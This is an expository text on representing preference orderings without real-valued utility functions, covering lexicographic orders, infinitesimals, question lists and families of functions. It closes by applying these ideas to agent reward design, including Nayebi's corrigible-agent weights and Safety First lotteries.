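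But if the levels can be any numbers from 0 to 1, even weak Pareto is too strong. The levels then include a sequence … < z₋₁ < z₀ < z₁ < … that is endless in both directions. In each of Basu and Mitra's streams, we replace the 1s in order by z₁, z₂, z₃, … and the 0s in order by z₀, z₋₁, z₋₂, …. If we change one 0 to a 1 before the replacement, every later generation moves up one step. The levels from the first generation through any later one are consecutive members of the sequence, and the change moves this run up one step. We can therefore rearrange these levels so that each of these generations is better off too. So one extra 1 is an improvement even under weak Pareto, and x(s) ranks above y(r) by the same reasoning.

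| Version of Pareto | Who has to gain | Utility function with levels 0 and 1? | With all levels from 0 to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | At least one generation | No | No |
| Intermediate | Infinitely many | No | No |
| Upper asymptotic | A share that does not tend to zero | No | No |
| Density-one | A share that tends to one | Yes | No |
| Almost weak | All but finitely many | Yes | No |
| Weak | All | Yes | No |

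The positive results have a serious drawback, because the functions they use can stay the same when many generations gain. When each generation's level is 0 or 1, raising the first million generations from 0 to 1 does not change the lower limit of the average, and no gain changes the lowest entry as long as one generation remains at 0.

### Accepting incompleteness

A ranking that is allowed to leave some pairs unranked can satisfy strong Pareto and anonymity and still have a simple description. Svensson's starting relation is one example. Another is the overtaking criterion, which ranks x above y if, from some n on, x's total over the first n generations exceeds y's by at least some fixed positive amount. It ranks (1, 1, 0, 0, …) above (1, 0, 0, 0, …), but does not rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because their totals are equal after every even number of generations.

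Zame also lists a criterion that ranks x above y if x has the larger discounted sum for every δ close enough to 1. As stated, this violates anonymity, because δ is larger than δ², so (1, 0, 0, …) ranks above (0, 1, 0, …). We can correct this by requiring the difference between the discounted sums to stay above some positive number as δ approaches 1.

An incomplete ordering can also lack a numerical representation. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007), in an earlier paper also titled *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, proved that no real-valued function always gives a stream a higher number than any stream it overtakes. In Basu and Mitra's streams, the total for y(r) eventually exceeds that for x(r) by 1, and the total for x(s) eventually exceeds that for y(r) by any amount we like, so such a function would need the same uncountable collection of intervals.

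### Keeping the ordering without a utility function

If we give up only the utility function, we can keep completeness and both ethical requirements. This has some appeal, because having a utility function is a technical property, not an ethical one. The lexicographic ordering of the plane has no utility function either, and anyone can still say which of two bundles ranks higher.

A planner who adopts one of Svensson's complete orderings cannot always do this. For some pairs, the ranking depends on choices that the axiom of choice guarantees but doesn't specify. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* finds that, for its version of Pareto and any set of levels, either a utility function with an explicit formula exists or every such ordering is non-constructive. It concludes that without a utility function, a policymaker cannot act on the mere fact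 that an ordering exists. With strong Pareto, a planner who wants a usable rule must either discount or leave some streams unranked.

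## Choosing and representing without a real-valued utility

When a ranking is explicit, comparing options two at a time is often enough to find a best one, even if no utility function represents the ranking.

### Best options on finite and compact menus

On a finite menu, we can go through the options once, always keeping the better of the current favourite and the next option. Each new favourite is at least as good as the previous one, so by transitivity the final favourite is at least as good as everything on the menu. A menu of n options takes n − 1 comparisons.

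An infinite menu may have no best option, even if a utility function exists. For example, if more is better and the menu contains every amount below 1, there is always a better amount. But we proved earlier, using only the ordering, that an upper semicontinuous ordering has a best option on every compact menu. This result therefore applies to the ordering built from uncountably many hills, which is continuous but has no utility function. Every compact subset of a metric space is separable, so by Debreu's theorem that ordering has a utility function on each compact menu, although no single function works for all of them.

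The lexicographic ordering of the plane is not upper semicontinuous. The bundle (3, 4) is worse than (3, 5), but the bundles (3 + 1/n, 4), which approach (3, 4), are all better than (3, 5). Even so, every non-empty compact menu in the plane has a lexicographically best bundle. The first coordinate is a continuous function, so it has a largest value a on the menu. The set of bundles with first coordinate equal to a is a closed subset of the menu, so it is also compact. The second coordinate therefore has a largest value on this set, and the bundle with that value is best.

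The same method works for any list of continuous criteria. Maximizing each criterion over the remaining options leaves a non-empty compact set for the next one. Because these sets are nested, they have a common member even if the list is infinite, so we can apply further criteria after infinitely many. *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) uses this argument for a ranking that compares the smallest entries of two vectors first, then the second smallest, and so on. If the menu is also convex, it has only one best vector. For example, (0, 1) and (1, 0) tie in this ranking, but their midpoint (1/2, 1/2) is better than both.

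A utility function is neither necessary nor sufficient for a best option to exist. A person who wants as little salt as possible, but not none, has a utility function but no best amount between zero and one gram. A lexicographic chooser has a best bundle on every compact menu even though no utility function represents their preferences.

Ordinary purchases may not reveal whether a utility function can represent someone's preferences. Suppose our wine drinker has income m and faces positive prices p₁ for wine and p₂ for bread. The best affordable bundle is (m/p₁, 0), which spends all the money on wine. Someone who cares only about wine, and so has the utility function x₁, buys the same bundle. An economist who sees only such purchases can predict them all with x₁. But x₁ can fail to predict choices from other menus, such as one that offers only (3, 5) and (3, 7), where it gives a tie.

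### Four substitutes

We need something more compact than a list of comparisons to record a whole ordering. The table shows four substitutes for a utility function, applied to three bundles of wine and bread. The lexicographic ordering ranks (2, 100) lowest, (3, 5) next and (3, 7) highest.

| Substitute | (2, 100) | (3, 5) | (3, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, compared lexicographically | (2, 100) | (3, 5) | (3, 7) |
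| Number with an infinitesimal part | 2 + 100ε | 3 + 5ε | 3 + 7ε |
| Answers to "at least 2.5 litres?", then "at least 6 loaves?" | no, yes | yes, no | yes, yes |
| Values of two functions from a family, u₂ and u₃ | 100/101 and 0 | 1 and 5/6 | 1 and 7/8 |

### Vectors

The simplest substitute for a real-valued utility is a vector of the two amounts, with vectors compared lexicographically. *The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman 1960) showed that every preference ordering can be represented by vectors of real numbers compared in this way. The vectors may have to be transfinite, with further components after an infinite sequence of them.

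We can construct such vectors by choosing one option z from each indifference class and well-ordering the chosen options. The vector for an option x has one component for each z, equal to 1 if x is at least as good as z and 0 otherwise. If y is better than x, then y has a 1 wherever x does, and also at the component for y's own class, where x has a 0. So at the first component where the two vectors differ, y has a 1 and x has a 0. If our three bundles were the only options, their vectors would be (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

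According to *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024), Chipman concluded from this theorem that utility is by nature a lexicographic vector, not a real number, and held that the vector is the easier concept to understand. Chipman preferred sequences of 0s and 1s even for orderings that have a real-valued utility function. The theorem shows that vectors are more general than real numbers, but it doesn't establish what utility is by nature. The vectors in the construction have as many components as there are indifference classes, and each component repeats part of the ranking.

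Vector utilities are less unique than real-valued ones. We can apply any strictly increasing function to the first component, and a different strictly increasing function to the second component for each value of the first, without changing the ranking. For example, replacing (x₁, x₂) by (x₁, x₂ − 1000x₁) turns the bundles (2, 100), (3, 5) and (3, 7) into (2, −1900), (3, −2995) and (3, −2993), which rank in the same order. Comparing second components is therefore meaningless when the first components differ. Chipman showed that an extra axiom, which allows comparisons of how strong preferences are, narrows the choice to transformations such as changes of scale.

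An ordering with a real-valued utility function always has one that is continuous in the order topology, but Knoblauch proved that an ordering represented by vectors of finite length may have no continuous representation of that kind. It has one, with the vectors given the topology of their lexicographic order, exactly when every option has an open set around it on which some real-valued utility function represents the ordering. The lexicographic plane meets this condition because each vertical line is open and x₂ is a utility function on it. The lexicographically ordered square [0, 1] × [0, 1] does not, because every open interval around (1/2, 0) contains uncountably many whole vertical lines.

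Knoblauch also considers a weaker requirement, that each component be a continuous real-valued function of the option. This suits the team of executives if each executive has a continuous utility function. One example is the open square, where both coordinates lie strictly between 0 and 1, with (1, 0) added as the best option. This ordering has no continuous representation by vectors, because no utility function exists on any open set around (1, 0). The vector (x₁, x₂) also fails the weaker requirement, because x₂ does not converge as bundles approach (1, 0). But the vector (x₁, x₂(1 − x₁)) meets it, because its second component converges to 0.

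A representation by transfinite sequences of 0s and 1s can also be discontinuous, even when the ordering is continuous. *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* fixes this with a technique related to the gap lemma. If the sequences used as values leave a half-open gap, it ties every sequence in the gap with the endpoint that is used as a value. Every continuous ordering then has a continuous representation, but the ranking of the values is constructed specifically for that ordering.

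We can still use calculus on vectors one component at a time, maximising the first component and then maximising the second among the options that maximise the first. Vectors are the natural choice when a person has a short list of ranked criteria, because a computer can store the vectors and sort them the way it sorts words.

### How many components an ordering needs

Giarlotta calls the smallest number of real components needed to represent an ordering its representability number. Apart from trivial cases, this number is 1 exactly when the ordering has a utility function. Knoblauch published an existence theorem for vectors of finite length in 2000, and Peter Wakker studied vectors with one real component followed by one yes-or-no component in 1988. The person who wants a room close to 20 degrees needs only vectors of Wakker's kind. The first component is minus the distance from 20, and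 the second records whether the room is warmer than 20.

The lexicographic ordering of triples of real numbers needs three components. Suppose two were enough, and call them f₁ and f₂. For each x, consider all triples that start with x. If f₁ is not constant on them, its values span an interval of positive length, and the intervals for different x don't overlap. There are only countably many such intervals, so for some x the function f₁ is constant on the triples that start with x. Then f₂ alone ranks those triples, which is impossible because they are ordered like the lexicographic plane, which has no utility function.

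Repeating the argument shows that lists of n real numbers need n components. Giarlotta credits Salma Kuhlmann with the general result, published in 1995, that lexicographically ordered sequences of any ordinal length need exactly that many components.

Some orderings need a vector with uncountably many components, a possibility Varma warned finance researchers about. A well-ordering of the real numbers, like the one in Zermelo's theorem, is an example with a single good. It contains a copy of ω₁, so it is long, and we saw earlier that no countable list of criteria represents a long ordering. Giarlotta proved that the representability number is exactly ω₁ for ω₁ itself and for every Aronszajn or Souslin chain. Vectors that represent these orderings exist, but they are not much use as descriptions.

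### Numbers with infinitesimals

A utility function can represent the lexicographic order on the plane if its values can include infinitesimals. A positive infinitesimal ε is greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, uses the utility function u(x, y) = x + εy. The utility of (3, 5) exceeds that of (2, 100) by 1 − 95ε, which is positive because 95ε is smaller than every positive real number. In general, if x is larger than x′, then x − x′ is a positive real number and is larger than any infinitesimal difference between εy and εy′. If x = x′, the point with the larger y has the higher utility.

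The real numbers contain no infinitesimals, so we need a larger number system. Rizza obtains one from the compactness theorem of logic, which applies to sentences that can quantify over numbers but not over sets of numbers. If every finite part of a collection of such sentences holds in some structure, then the whole collection holds in some structure. We take all such sentences that are true of the real numbers and add the sentence "c is greater than r" for every real number r. A finite part contains only finitely many of the added sentences, so the real numbers satisfy it if c is large enough. Therefore some number system satisfies the whole collection. In that system, c is greater than every real number, so 1/c is a positive infinitesimal.

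The same theorem gives a utility function of this kind for every preference ordering. We name one number for each indifference class and require better classes to have larger numbers. Any finite set of these requirements involves only finitely many classes, and a finite ordering always has a utility function. By the theorem, some extension of the real numbers therefore contains numbers that meet all the requirements at once. Rizza credits this general result to Skala, with a shorter presentation by Narens. Both use a different construction of the number system.

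Rizza's own results cover fewer orderings but are more explicit. If an ordering is a lexicographic combination of two rankings with utility functions f and g, then f + εg represents it in any extension of the reals that contains a positive infinitesimal ε. For three criteria with values x, y and z, the formula is x + εy + ε²z. The values of g may include infinitesimals but must not be infinitely large, because ε times an infinitely large number may be an ordinary number, which could outweigh a difference in f. Rizza also outlines how to obtain almost all of these results without the axiom of choice.

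The choice of ε is arbitrary, since replacing it by 2ε or ε² gives another utility function. Real utilities are no less arbitrary, because they are unique only up to a strictly increasing transformation.

The more serious loss is continuity. The function x + εy is not continuous when the ordering defines nearness between bundles and the order of the numbers defines nearness between values, although Rizza states that it is. The interval from 3 + 5ε − ε² to 3 + 5ε + ε² contains the value of (3, 5) but not the value of any other bundle, even though the bundles (3, 5 + 1/n) approach (3, 5).

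A different formula wouldn't help, because a continuous function with values in such a number system is constant on every vertical line. Suppose it took two values a < b on one vertical line. Let S be the set of numbers smaller than a + (b − a)/n for every positive whole number n. S contains a but not b. Moving a number by an infinitesimal fraction of b − a never takes it into or out of S, so S and its complement are both open. The line would then split into two non-empty open parts, one where the function's values lie in S and one where they don't, which is impossible because the line is connected.

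Bounded sets can also lack a least upper bound. The numbers ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on are all below 1, but if s is an upper bound for them, so is s − ε. So calculus arguments that rely on least upper bounds don't carry over directly, though arguments that use only arithmetic and inequalities do, because the new system satisfies the same sentences about numbers.

Infinitesimals have no advantage over vectors for ranking alone, since a computer would store 3 + 5ε as the pair (3, 5) and compare pairs lexicographically. They are useful for multiplying or dividing utilities, or for reusing a formula written for real utilities, while keeping one criterion negligible relative to another. If the menu is finite and known in advance, a small real weight is simpler. For example, x + wy ranks our three bundles correctly for every positive w below 1/95.

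### Ordered yes-or-no questions

Mandler replaces the components of a vector with criteria that each divide the options into at most two groups. Each criterion works like a question for which "yes" is better. To compare two options, we go through the questions in a fixed order until the answers differ, and we prefer the option with the "yes".

The 0s and 1s in Chipman's vectors are answers to such questions, so every preference ordering can be represented by yes-or-no questions. Mandler then asks how long the list has to be. For a finite ordering with n indifference classes, the minimum is log₂ n, rounded up. We number the classes from 0 to n − 1, write the numbers in binary, and use each question to find one digit. So ten questions are enough for 1000 classes, which would otherwise take 499,500 pairwise rankings.

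An ordering has a utility function exactly when a list of yes-or-no questions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, finite or infinite, represents it. Given a utility function u, the questions "is u(x) at least r?" for every rational r, listed in any order, represent the ordering because a rational number separates any two different utilities. Conversely, given such a list, let u(x) be the sum of 3⁻ⁿ over every n for which the answer to question n is yes. If two options first differ at question n, later questions can change the difference between their sums by at most half of 3⁻ⁿ, so the option with the yes has the higher utility.

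The lexicographic plane needs a longer list of questions. For every rational r, we first ask whether the amount of wine is at least r, and after all of these we ask the same questions about bread. The answers for (2, 100) and (3, 5) differ when we ask about 2.5 litres of wine, so we can rank them after finitely many questions. The answers for (3, 5) and (3, 7) are the same for all the infinitely many questions about wine, so we have to use the questions about bread to rank them.

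We can't shorten this list to an endless one followed by finitely many further questions. An endless list has its own utility function f, which never gives a worse bundle a higher value. f is constant on all but countably many vertical lines, by the usual argument about non-overlapping intervals. Each line where f is constant contains infinitely many bundles, and k more questions can separate at most 2ᵏ of them.

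Mandler still counts the lexicographic plane as concise, because countably many questions distinguish its uncountably many indifference classes. An ordering with countably infinitely many classes has a utility function but is not concise, since it needs as many questions as it has classes. ω₁ also needs as many questions as it has classes. Whether an ordering has a utility function is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to describe.

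Using the order of the questions greatly reduces how many we need. The order makes no difference if we allow only questions for which everything better than a "yes" option also gets a yes, because two such questions never rank the same pair of options in opposite ways. Gorno and Monteiro show that, if an ordering needs infinitely many such questions, the smallest sufficient number equals the size of its smallest order-dense set. For the lexicographic plane, this is the number of points on the real line. The question "at least 6 loaves?" is not of this kind, because (2, 100) gets a yes while the better bundle (3, 5) gets a no. We can still use it if we ask all the wine questions first.

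Mandler also generalises the order-dense criterion to larger sets. If an ordering has an infinite order-dense set D, it can be represented by asking "is x better than d?" and "is x at least as good as d?" for each d in D. The converse requires a condition on size. Suppose S is an infinite cardinal such that 2ᵏ < S for every cardinal k < S. Then an ordering can be represented by a list of S questions exactly when it has an order-dense set with at most S members. The condition ensures that, counting every stopping point before the end of the list, there are at most S possible sequences of answers in total. The first infinite cardinal meets the condition, since 2ᵏ is finite for every finite k, and in that case the theorem becomes the original criterion for a utility function.

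A person who can't ask infinitely many questions about wine before getting to bread can alternate between the two. The list could start with "at least 2.5 litres?" and "at least 6 loaves?" and then cover every other rational threshold for both goods. A rational number lies between any two different amounts, so some question separates any two different bundles, and the first such question ranks them. This ordering has no ties between different bundles, prefers more of either good, and has a utility function. It agrees with the lexicographic ordering on our three bundles but puts (2.9, 7) above (3, 5), because the question about 6 loaves comes before any that separates 2.9 from 3 litres. Moving more of the wine questions to the front brings it closer to the lexicographic ordering.

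Orderings like this have utility functions that give every bundle its own real number. Mandler uses them to correct a common textbook explanation, that the lexicographic plane has no utility function because a plane contains too many bundles to number this way. The functions have discontinuities in every open region but are differentiable almost everywhere. Mandler also uses these orderings to answer the psychologist Amos Tversky, who objected in 1972 to the role of indifference in utility theory. A chooser who is never indifferent between different bundles can still maximise a utility function.

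A list of questions is a suitable way to describe how someone actually decides, as long as the list is finite or an infinite sequence with a first question, a second, and so on. The preference ordering doesn't determine which questions a particular person uses or, in general, how long their list is.

### Families of functions

A family of real-valued functions represents an ordering if y is at least as good as x exactly when every function in the family gives y at least as high a value as x. No function has priority over another. Such a family always exists, because for each option z we can include the function that is 1 for options at least as good as z and 0 for all others. But this family only restates the ordering.

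We can adapt Bosi and Estevan's functions on the open square to our bundles of wine and bread. For each r ≥ 0, let uᵣ(x, y) be 0 if x < r, y/(1 + y) if x = r, and 1 if x > r. In the table, u₃ distinguishes all three bundles, while u₂ separates (2, 100) from the other two but gives both of those the value 1. As on the open square, distinguishing every pair takes uncountably many of these functions. Any family of functions that represents an ordering without a utility function must also be uncountable, because a suitable weighted sum of countably many such functions would be a utility function.

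A family of continuous functions can represent any continuous ordering, even a long one. Bosi and Estevan cite a lemma by Herden and Pallack that, for any x ≺ y in such an ordering, there is a continuous function that gives y a higher value than x and never gives a worse option a higher value than a better one. Collecting these functions for all pairs produces the family. The family is not unique, and a computer can't work through uncountably many functions, but the usual tools of analysis apply to each one.

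Families of utility functions are more informative for incomplete preferences, which economists developed them to represent. Suppose a family consists of just two functions, the amount of wine and the amount of bread. It ranks (3, 7) above (3, 5) but doesn't rank (2, 100) against either, because (2, 100) has less wine and more bread. Comparing the same two functions in order of priority, as a vector does, gives the complete lexicographic ordering. When a chooser has several criteria and no priority among them, a family describes the preference correctly, while a vector would add rankings that the chooser doesn't have.

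### Whether to insist on real numbers

The main practical reason to prefer real-valued utility is that it helps with optimisation, especially when the function is continuous, as *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* notes. Every nonempty bounded set of real numbers also has a least upper bound, which isn't true in number systems with infinitesimals, and one real number is easier to handle than a transfinite vector. These are reasons of convenience and don't show that a rational person's preferences must have a utility function. A best option can exist even when no utility function does.

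Chipman objected that requiring utility to be real-valued means assuming a countable order-dense set of options, and that countability itself has no intuitive appeal in economics. It is hard to see what fact about a consumer's tastes would correspond to the difference between a countable and an uncountable set.

One reply is that economists rarely assume countability directly. For bundles of finitely many goods, it follows from continuity, which has a clearer meaning. Chipman similarly proved that a purely topological axiom, the Axiom of Substitution, reduces the vector to a single real component. But economists must then justify the topological assumption. With infinitely many goods, continuity may not be enough, and they have to choose a topology or impose bounds on the ordering.

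Mandler's lists suggest a more direct answer because they connect countability with choosing. An ordering has a utility function exactly when some fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions settles every strict preference after finitely many answers, though the number of answers may have no upper limit. For our wine drinker, the questions need not end if the only way to compare two amounts of wine is to ask about one threshold after another. No finite number of such questions can establish that two glasses contain exactly the same amount, and the bread doesn't count until that is established. Rounding the amounts of wine, as in the earlier examples, removes this difficulty.

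## Building agents that follow such orderings

A computer program stores each outcome in a limited number of bits, so it can distinguish only finitely many outcomes. Under certainty, its ranking therefore always has a utility function, even if it compares several criteria lexicographically. The lexicographic ordering of the real plane has no utility function, and as a program approximates that ordering with finer measurements, its utility function needs larger and larger numbers.

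### How large the weights must be

Suppose a delivery robot ranks its plans by a safety score x from 0 to 1, measured in steps of 10⁻⁶, and breaks ties by its earnings y, which range from 0 to 1,000. The weighted sum wx + y represents this ranking if one step of safety outweighs the whole range of earnings. This requires w × 10⁻⁶ > 1,000, or w > 10⁹. If w is exactly 10⁹, a plan with x = 0 and y = 1,000 ties with a safer plan with x = 10⁻⁶ and y = 0.

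The weight w must exceed the range of y divided by the smallest step in x. The required weight grows without bound as that step shrinks, so no weight is large enough if x can be any number from 0 to 1.

Computer arithmetic sets a limit well before that. Most programs store real numbers in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits and so separates neighbouring whole numbers only up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. Beyond this point, adding a small number can leave the total unchanged. For example, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶. The table shows the effect on the robot's score when the weight is twice the minimum.

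| Step in x | Weight w | Gap between neighbouring stored numbers near w |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.00000024 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.25 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 256 |

With the smallest step, a perfectly safe plan that earns 100 gets the same score as one that earns nothing. Adding criteria makes the problem worse. Five criteria with a thousand levels each give 10¹⁵ combinations, which still fit, but ten thousand levels each give 10²⁰, which do not. A program that stores the criteria separately and compares them in order avoids the problem.

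Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a weighted sum of this kind to design an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off. The agent has five objectives, in descending order of weight: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing its task. The utility of the task lies between −B and B. One of Nayebi's conditions is that the weight on side effects must exceed 2B/|c_min| times the weight on the task, where 2B is the largest possible gain on the task and |c_min| acts as the smallest side-effect penalty that the weights have to enforce. As in the robot's rule, this ratio is the range of one criterion divided by the step in the other. If smaller penalties are possible, a gain on the task can outweigh them.

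Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but with fixed weights it is an ordinary real-valued utility function. Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure when the agent learns its objectives imperfectly. The bound is Cε, where ε combines the errors in planning and in the learned utility, and C is the sum of the reciprocals of the margins by which the weights satisfy the conditions. The bound improves only if the errors become smaller relative to the margins. Making all the weights ten times larger doesn't help, because it divides C by ten but multiplies ε by ten.

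Badly chosen weights can let secondary criteria outweigh primary ones even when the numbers are small. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, using a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. Its "lexicographic reward" counts only primary items if an idea meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts every item the idea meets. An idea that meets all five primary items gets 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary items gets 7. Counting every item is meant to encourage progress early in training, but the resulting ranking is not lexicographic. Giving five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item would make it lexicographic, since one primary item would then outweigh all four secondary ones.

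### Learned scores

Designers often train a neural network on examples to produce the score. A standard network's output is a continuous function of its inputs, so when the first criterion varies continuously, the score either ignores the second criterion or misranks some pairs. This follows from the earlier argument that no continuous utility function can represent the lexicographic order on the plane.

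If both criteria range from 0 to 1 and we pick two options at random, wx + y misranks them with a probability of about 1/(3w), which is one pair in 3,000 for w = 1000. But an agent that searches for the highest score doesn't pick at random, so it can still choose the wrong option. Suppose the available options are the points with x = 1 − y², so that near y = 0 a small increase in y reduces x very little. The lexicographically best option is (1, 0), but the weighted sum is largest at y = 1/(2w), so the agent gives up some of the first criterion however large w is.

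The loss in x is small, however. The maximiser of wx + y falls short of the best available x by at most the range of y divided by w, because a larger shortfall would lower wx by more than y could rise. For many purposes this guarantee is as good as a lexicographic ordering. A learned score has no such guarantee unless we can also bound its errors on the options the search finds.

### Continuity in probabilities

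Agents usually act without knowing exactly what will happen, so they have to rank lotteries, which give each outcome a probability. The independence axiom requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is better. The continuity axiom requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

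This Continuity axiom is about probabilities, whereas the continuity in earlier sections depended on a topology on the options. The axiom has several versions, but *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) shows that three common ones are equivalent for orderings that are complete, transitive and independent.

An ordering can have a utility function when outcomes are certain but none over lotteries. Suppose a delivery can arrive on time, arrive late, or end in a fatal accident. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent the ranking of these outcomes. Now suppose the agent treats the accident as infinitely bad. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses this as an axiom called Safety First, under which any lottery with a positive chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery without one.

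Safety First violates Continuity. It ranks a guaranteed late delivery between an on-time delivery and an accident, but no mixture of those two is exactly as good as the late delivery. A mixture with any chance of an accident is worse than the late delivery, and a mixture with no chance of one is just an on-time delivery, which is better.

Safety First and Independence together imply that all lotteries are ranked first by their probability of safety. Suppose one lottery is safe with probability α and another with a smaller probability β. Both contain at least a 1 − α chance of an accident, and Independence lets us remove this common part. What remains of the first lottery is safe, while what remains of the second still contains a chance of an accident, so the first is better. If α = β, removing the common part leaves two safe lotteries, and the original lotteries are ranked in the same order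 as these.

No real-valued function represents the ordering, even if the function need not be an expected value. For every t between 0 and 1, let xₜ be the lottery with probability t of a late delivery and 1 − t of an accident, and let yₜ be the same lottery with an on-time delivery in place of the late one. Then yₜ is better than xₜ, and xₛ is better than yₜ whenever s is greater than t. The pairs (xₜ, yₜ) are labelled by real numbers and ordered as in the lexicographic plane, so the ordering is planar.

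The same is true of every complete, transitive and independent ordering that violates Continuity. Suppose p is better than q and q is better than r, but no mixture of p and r ties with q. Let L(a) be the lottery that gives p with probability a and r otherwise. As a increases, L(a) improves and passes q at some value c. Suppose L(c) is better than q (the argument is similar if it is worse). Let xₜ be an equal mixture of L(t) and q, and let yₜ be an equal mixture of L(t) and L(c). By Independence, yₜ is better than xₜ. If s = t + δ for a small δ, then yₜ is the same lottery as an equal mixture of L(s) and L(c − δ). Since q is better than L(c − δ), xₛ is better than yₜ. A larger s makes xₛ even better, so the ordering is again planar.

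A program that records risk in steps of 10⁻⁶ can still use expected utility. If the utilities of deliveries range from 0 to 1,000, giving an accident a utility below −10⁹ makes one step of risk outweigh any difference in deliveries. This is the weight that the robot needed under certainty, and it too grows without bound as the steps get smaller.

### Hausner's theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an ordering of lotteries is complete, transitive, independent and continuous exactly when the expected value of some real-valued function on the outcomes represents it. In 1954, Melvin Hausner published a version that doesn't require continuity. In his version, utilities are vectors, and the agent compares their expected values lexicographically.

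Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem with a finite number of components and no condition on the number of outcomes. This is correct for finitely many outcomes, where the vectors need at most one component fewer than there are outcomes, but it can fail for infinitely many. Suppose an outcome is the number of steps that a machine completes before it stops. An agent compares lotteries by the probability of completing at least one step, breaking ties by the probability of completing at least two, and so on. This ordering is complete, transitive and independent, and each step is infinitely less important than the one before it. If the vectors had length d, the first component to reflect the gain from each step would have to come later in the vector than the one for the previous step, so no component would be left after d steps.

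The example also contradicts a general theorem by Shakerinava and colleagues about sequences of events. The theorem adds an axiom of memorylessness, which says that past events don't affect the ranking of future ones. The ordering satisfies this axiom, because adding one completed step to the start of every sequence leaves the ranking unchanged, but it still needs infinitely many components. The example doesn't affect their results about a single unsafe outcome, where two components are enough.

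Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives Hausner's theorem more directly and notes the finite-dimensional case separately. Nakamura's *Finite-dimensional utilities* (2000) gives axioms that are sufficient for a finite-dimensional representation, and shows that they are also necessary on a mixture space, an abstract version of the set of lotteries.

### The reward hypothesis

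In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring high total reward, where each reward is a real number. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions.

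Completeness, transitivity, Independence and Continuity give each history a utility, but the reward for a step could still depend on everything that happened before it. Bowling and colleagues want rewards that depend only on the latest step, so they add a fifth axiom, under which putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a discount factor that depends on that step. They prove that such a reward function and discount exist exactly when the ranking satisfies all five axioms. They also mention Hausner's work as the generalisation without Continuity.

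*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that a designer who writes down a reward function forces the goal to satisfy these axioms. It discusses values that are hard to compare, which conflict with Completeness, and attitudes to risk that conflict with Independence. Safety First conflicts with another axiom, Continuity, so no single reward function can express it for every possible probability.

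Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may still be enough in one known environment. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many fixed rules for choosing an action in each state. There is then a smallest nonzero difference in risk between any two of these rules, and a large enough penalty for accidents makes even that difference decisive. How large the penalty must be depends on the environment, so a penalty that works for a robot in one city may be too small in another.

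### A reward with two components

Under Safety First, we can give the unsafe outcome the vector (−1, 0) and each safe outcome the vector (0, v), where v is its ordinary utility. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that these vectors suffice to represent the ordering if it is complete, transitive and independent, and satisfies Continuity among the safe lotteries. A lottery that is safe with probability α then has the expected vector (α − 1, αV), where V is its expected utility given that nothing unsafe happens. They use V itself as the second component, which gives the same ranking because the agent compares second components only when the values of α are equal. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* had already proved a similar theorem for orderings that are continuous on one part of the lotteries and treat everything outside it as incommensurable.

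*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) introduced the axiom of memorylessness for sequences of events. It also assumed Continuity, and so obtained ordinary rewards. Without Continuity, the future has a safety component −q, where q is the probability that something unsafe happens, and a reward component U. Putting a safe event with reward r before that future leaves the safety component at −q and changes the reward component to (1 − q)r + γU, where γ is the discount for that event. So the agent counts r only in the cases where the future turns out to be safe.

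Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a small map where an agent has four steps to move. Each move out of a green, red or blue state carries a 0.1 chance of an unsafe event, and grey states give rewards. A route with one risky move is safe with probability 0.9, and a route with two is safe with probability 0.81. From the green state, the best policy goes left, because the route on the right gives more reward but is less safe. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the best policy goes right for the higher reward. The agent must track the probability of safety and the expected reward separately.

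### Constraints instead of priorities

Engineers more often treat safety as a constraint than as a first priority. In a constrained decision process, the agent maximises its expected reward subject to limits on expected costs. Suppose a bold action has reward 1 and cost 1, a cautious action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the expected cost must not exceed 1/2. The best policy takes each action with probability 1/2. An agent that puts minimising cost ahead of reward always takes the cautious action.

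Constraints violate Independence as well as Continuity. In this example, the cautious action is better than the bold one, which breaks the limit. But if we mix each of them equally with the cautious action, the mixture that includes the bold action meets the limit and has the higher reward, so the ranking reverses. Continuity fails because the fair coin toss is the best lottery and the certain bold action breaks the limit, as does every mixture of the two that includes any extra chance of the bold action. No such mixture is exactly as good as the cautious action. (Bowling and colleagues make the same two points with a four-history example, but as printed its two halves conflict. One requires a certain history to satisfy the constraint, and the other requires it to violate it.)

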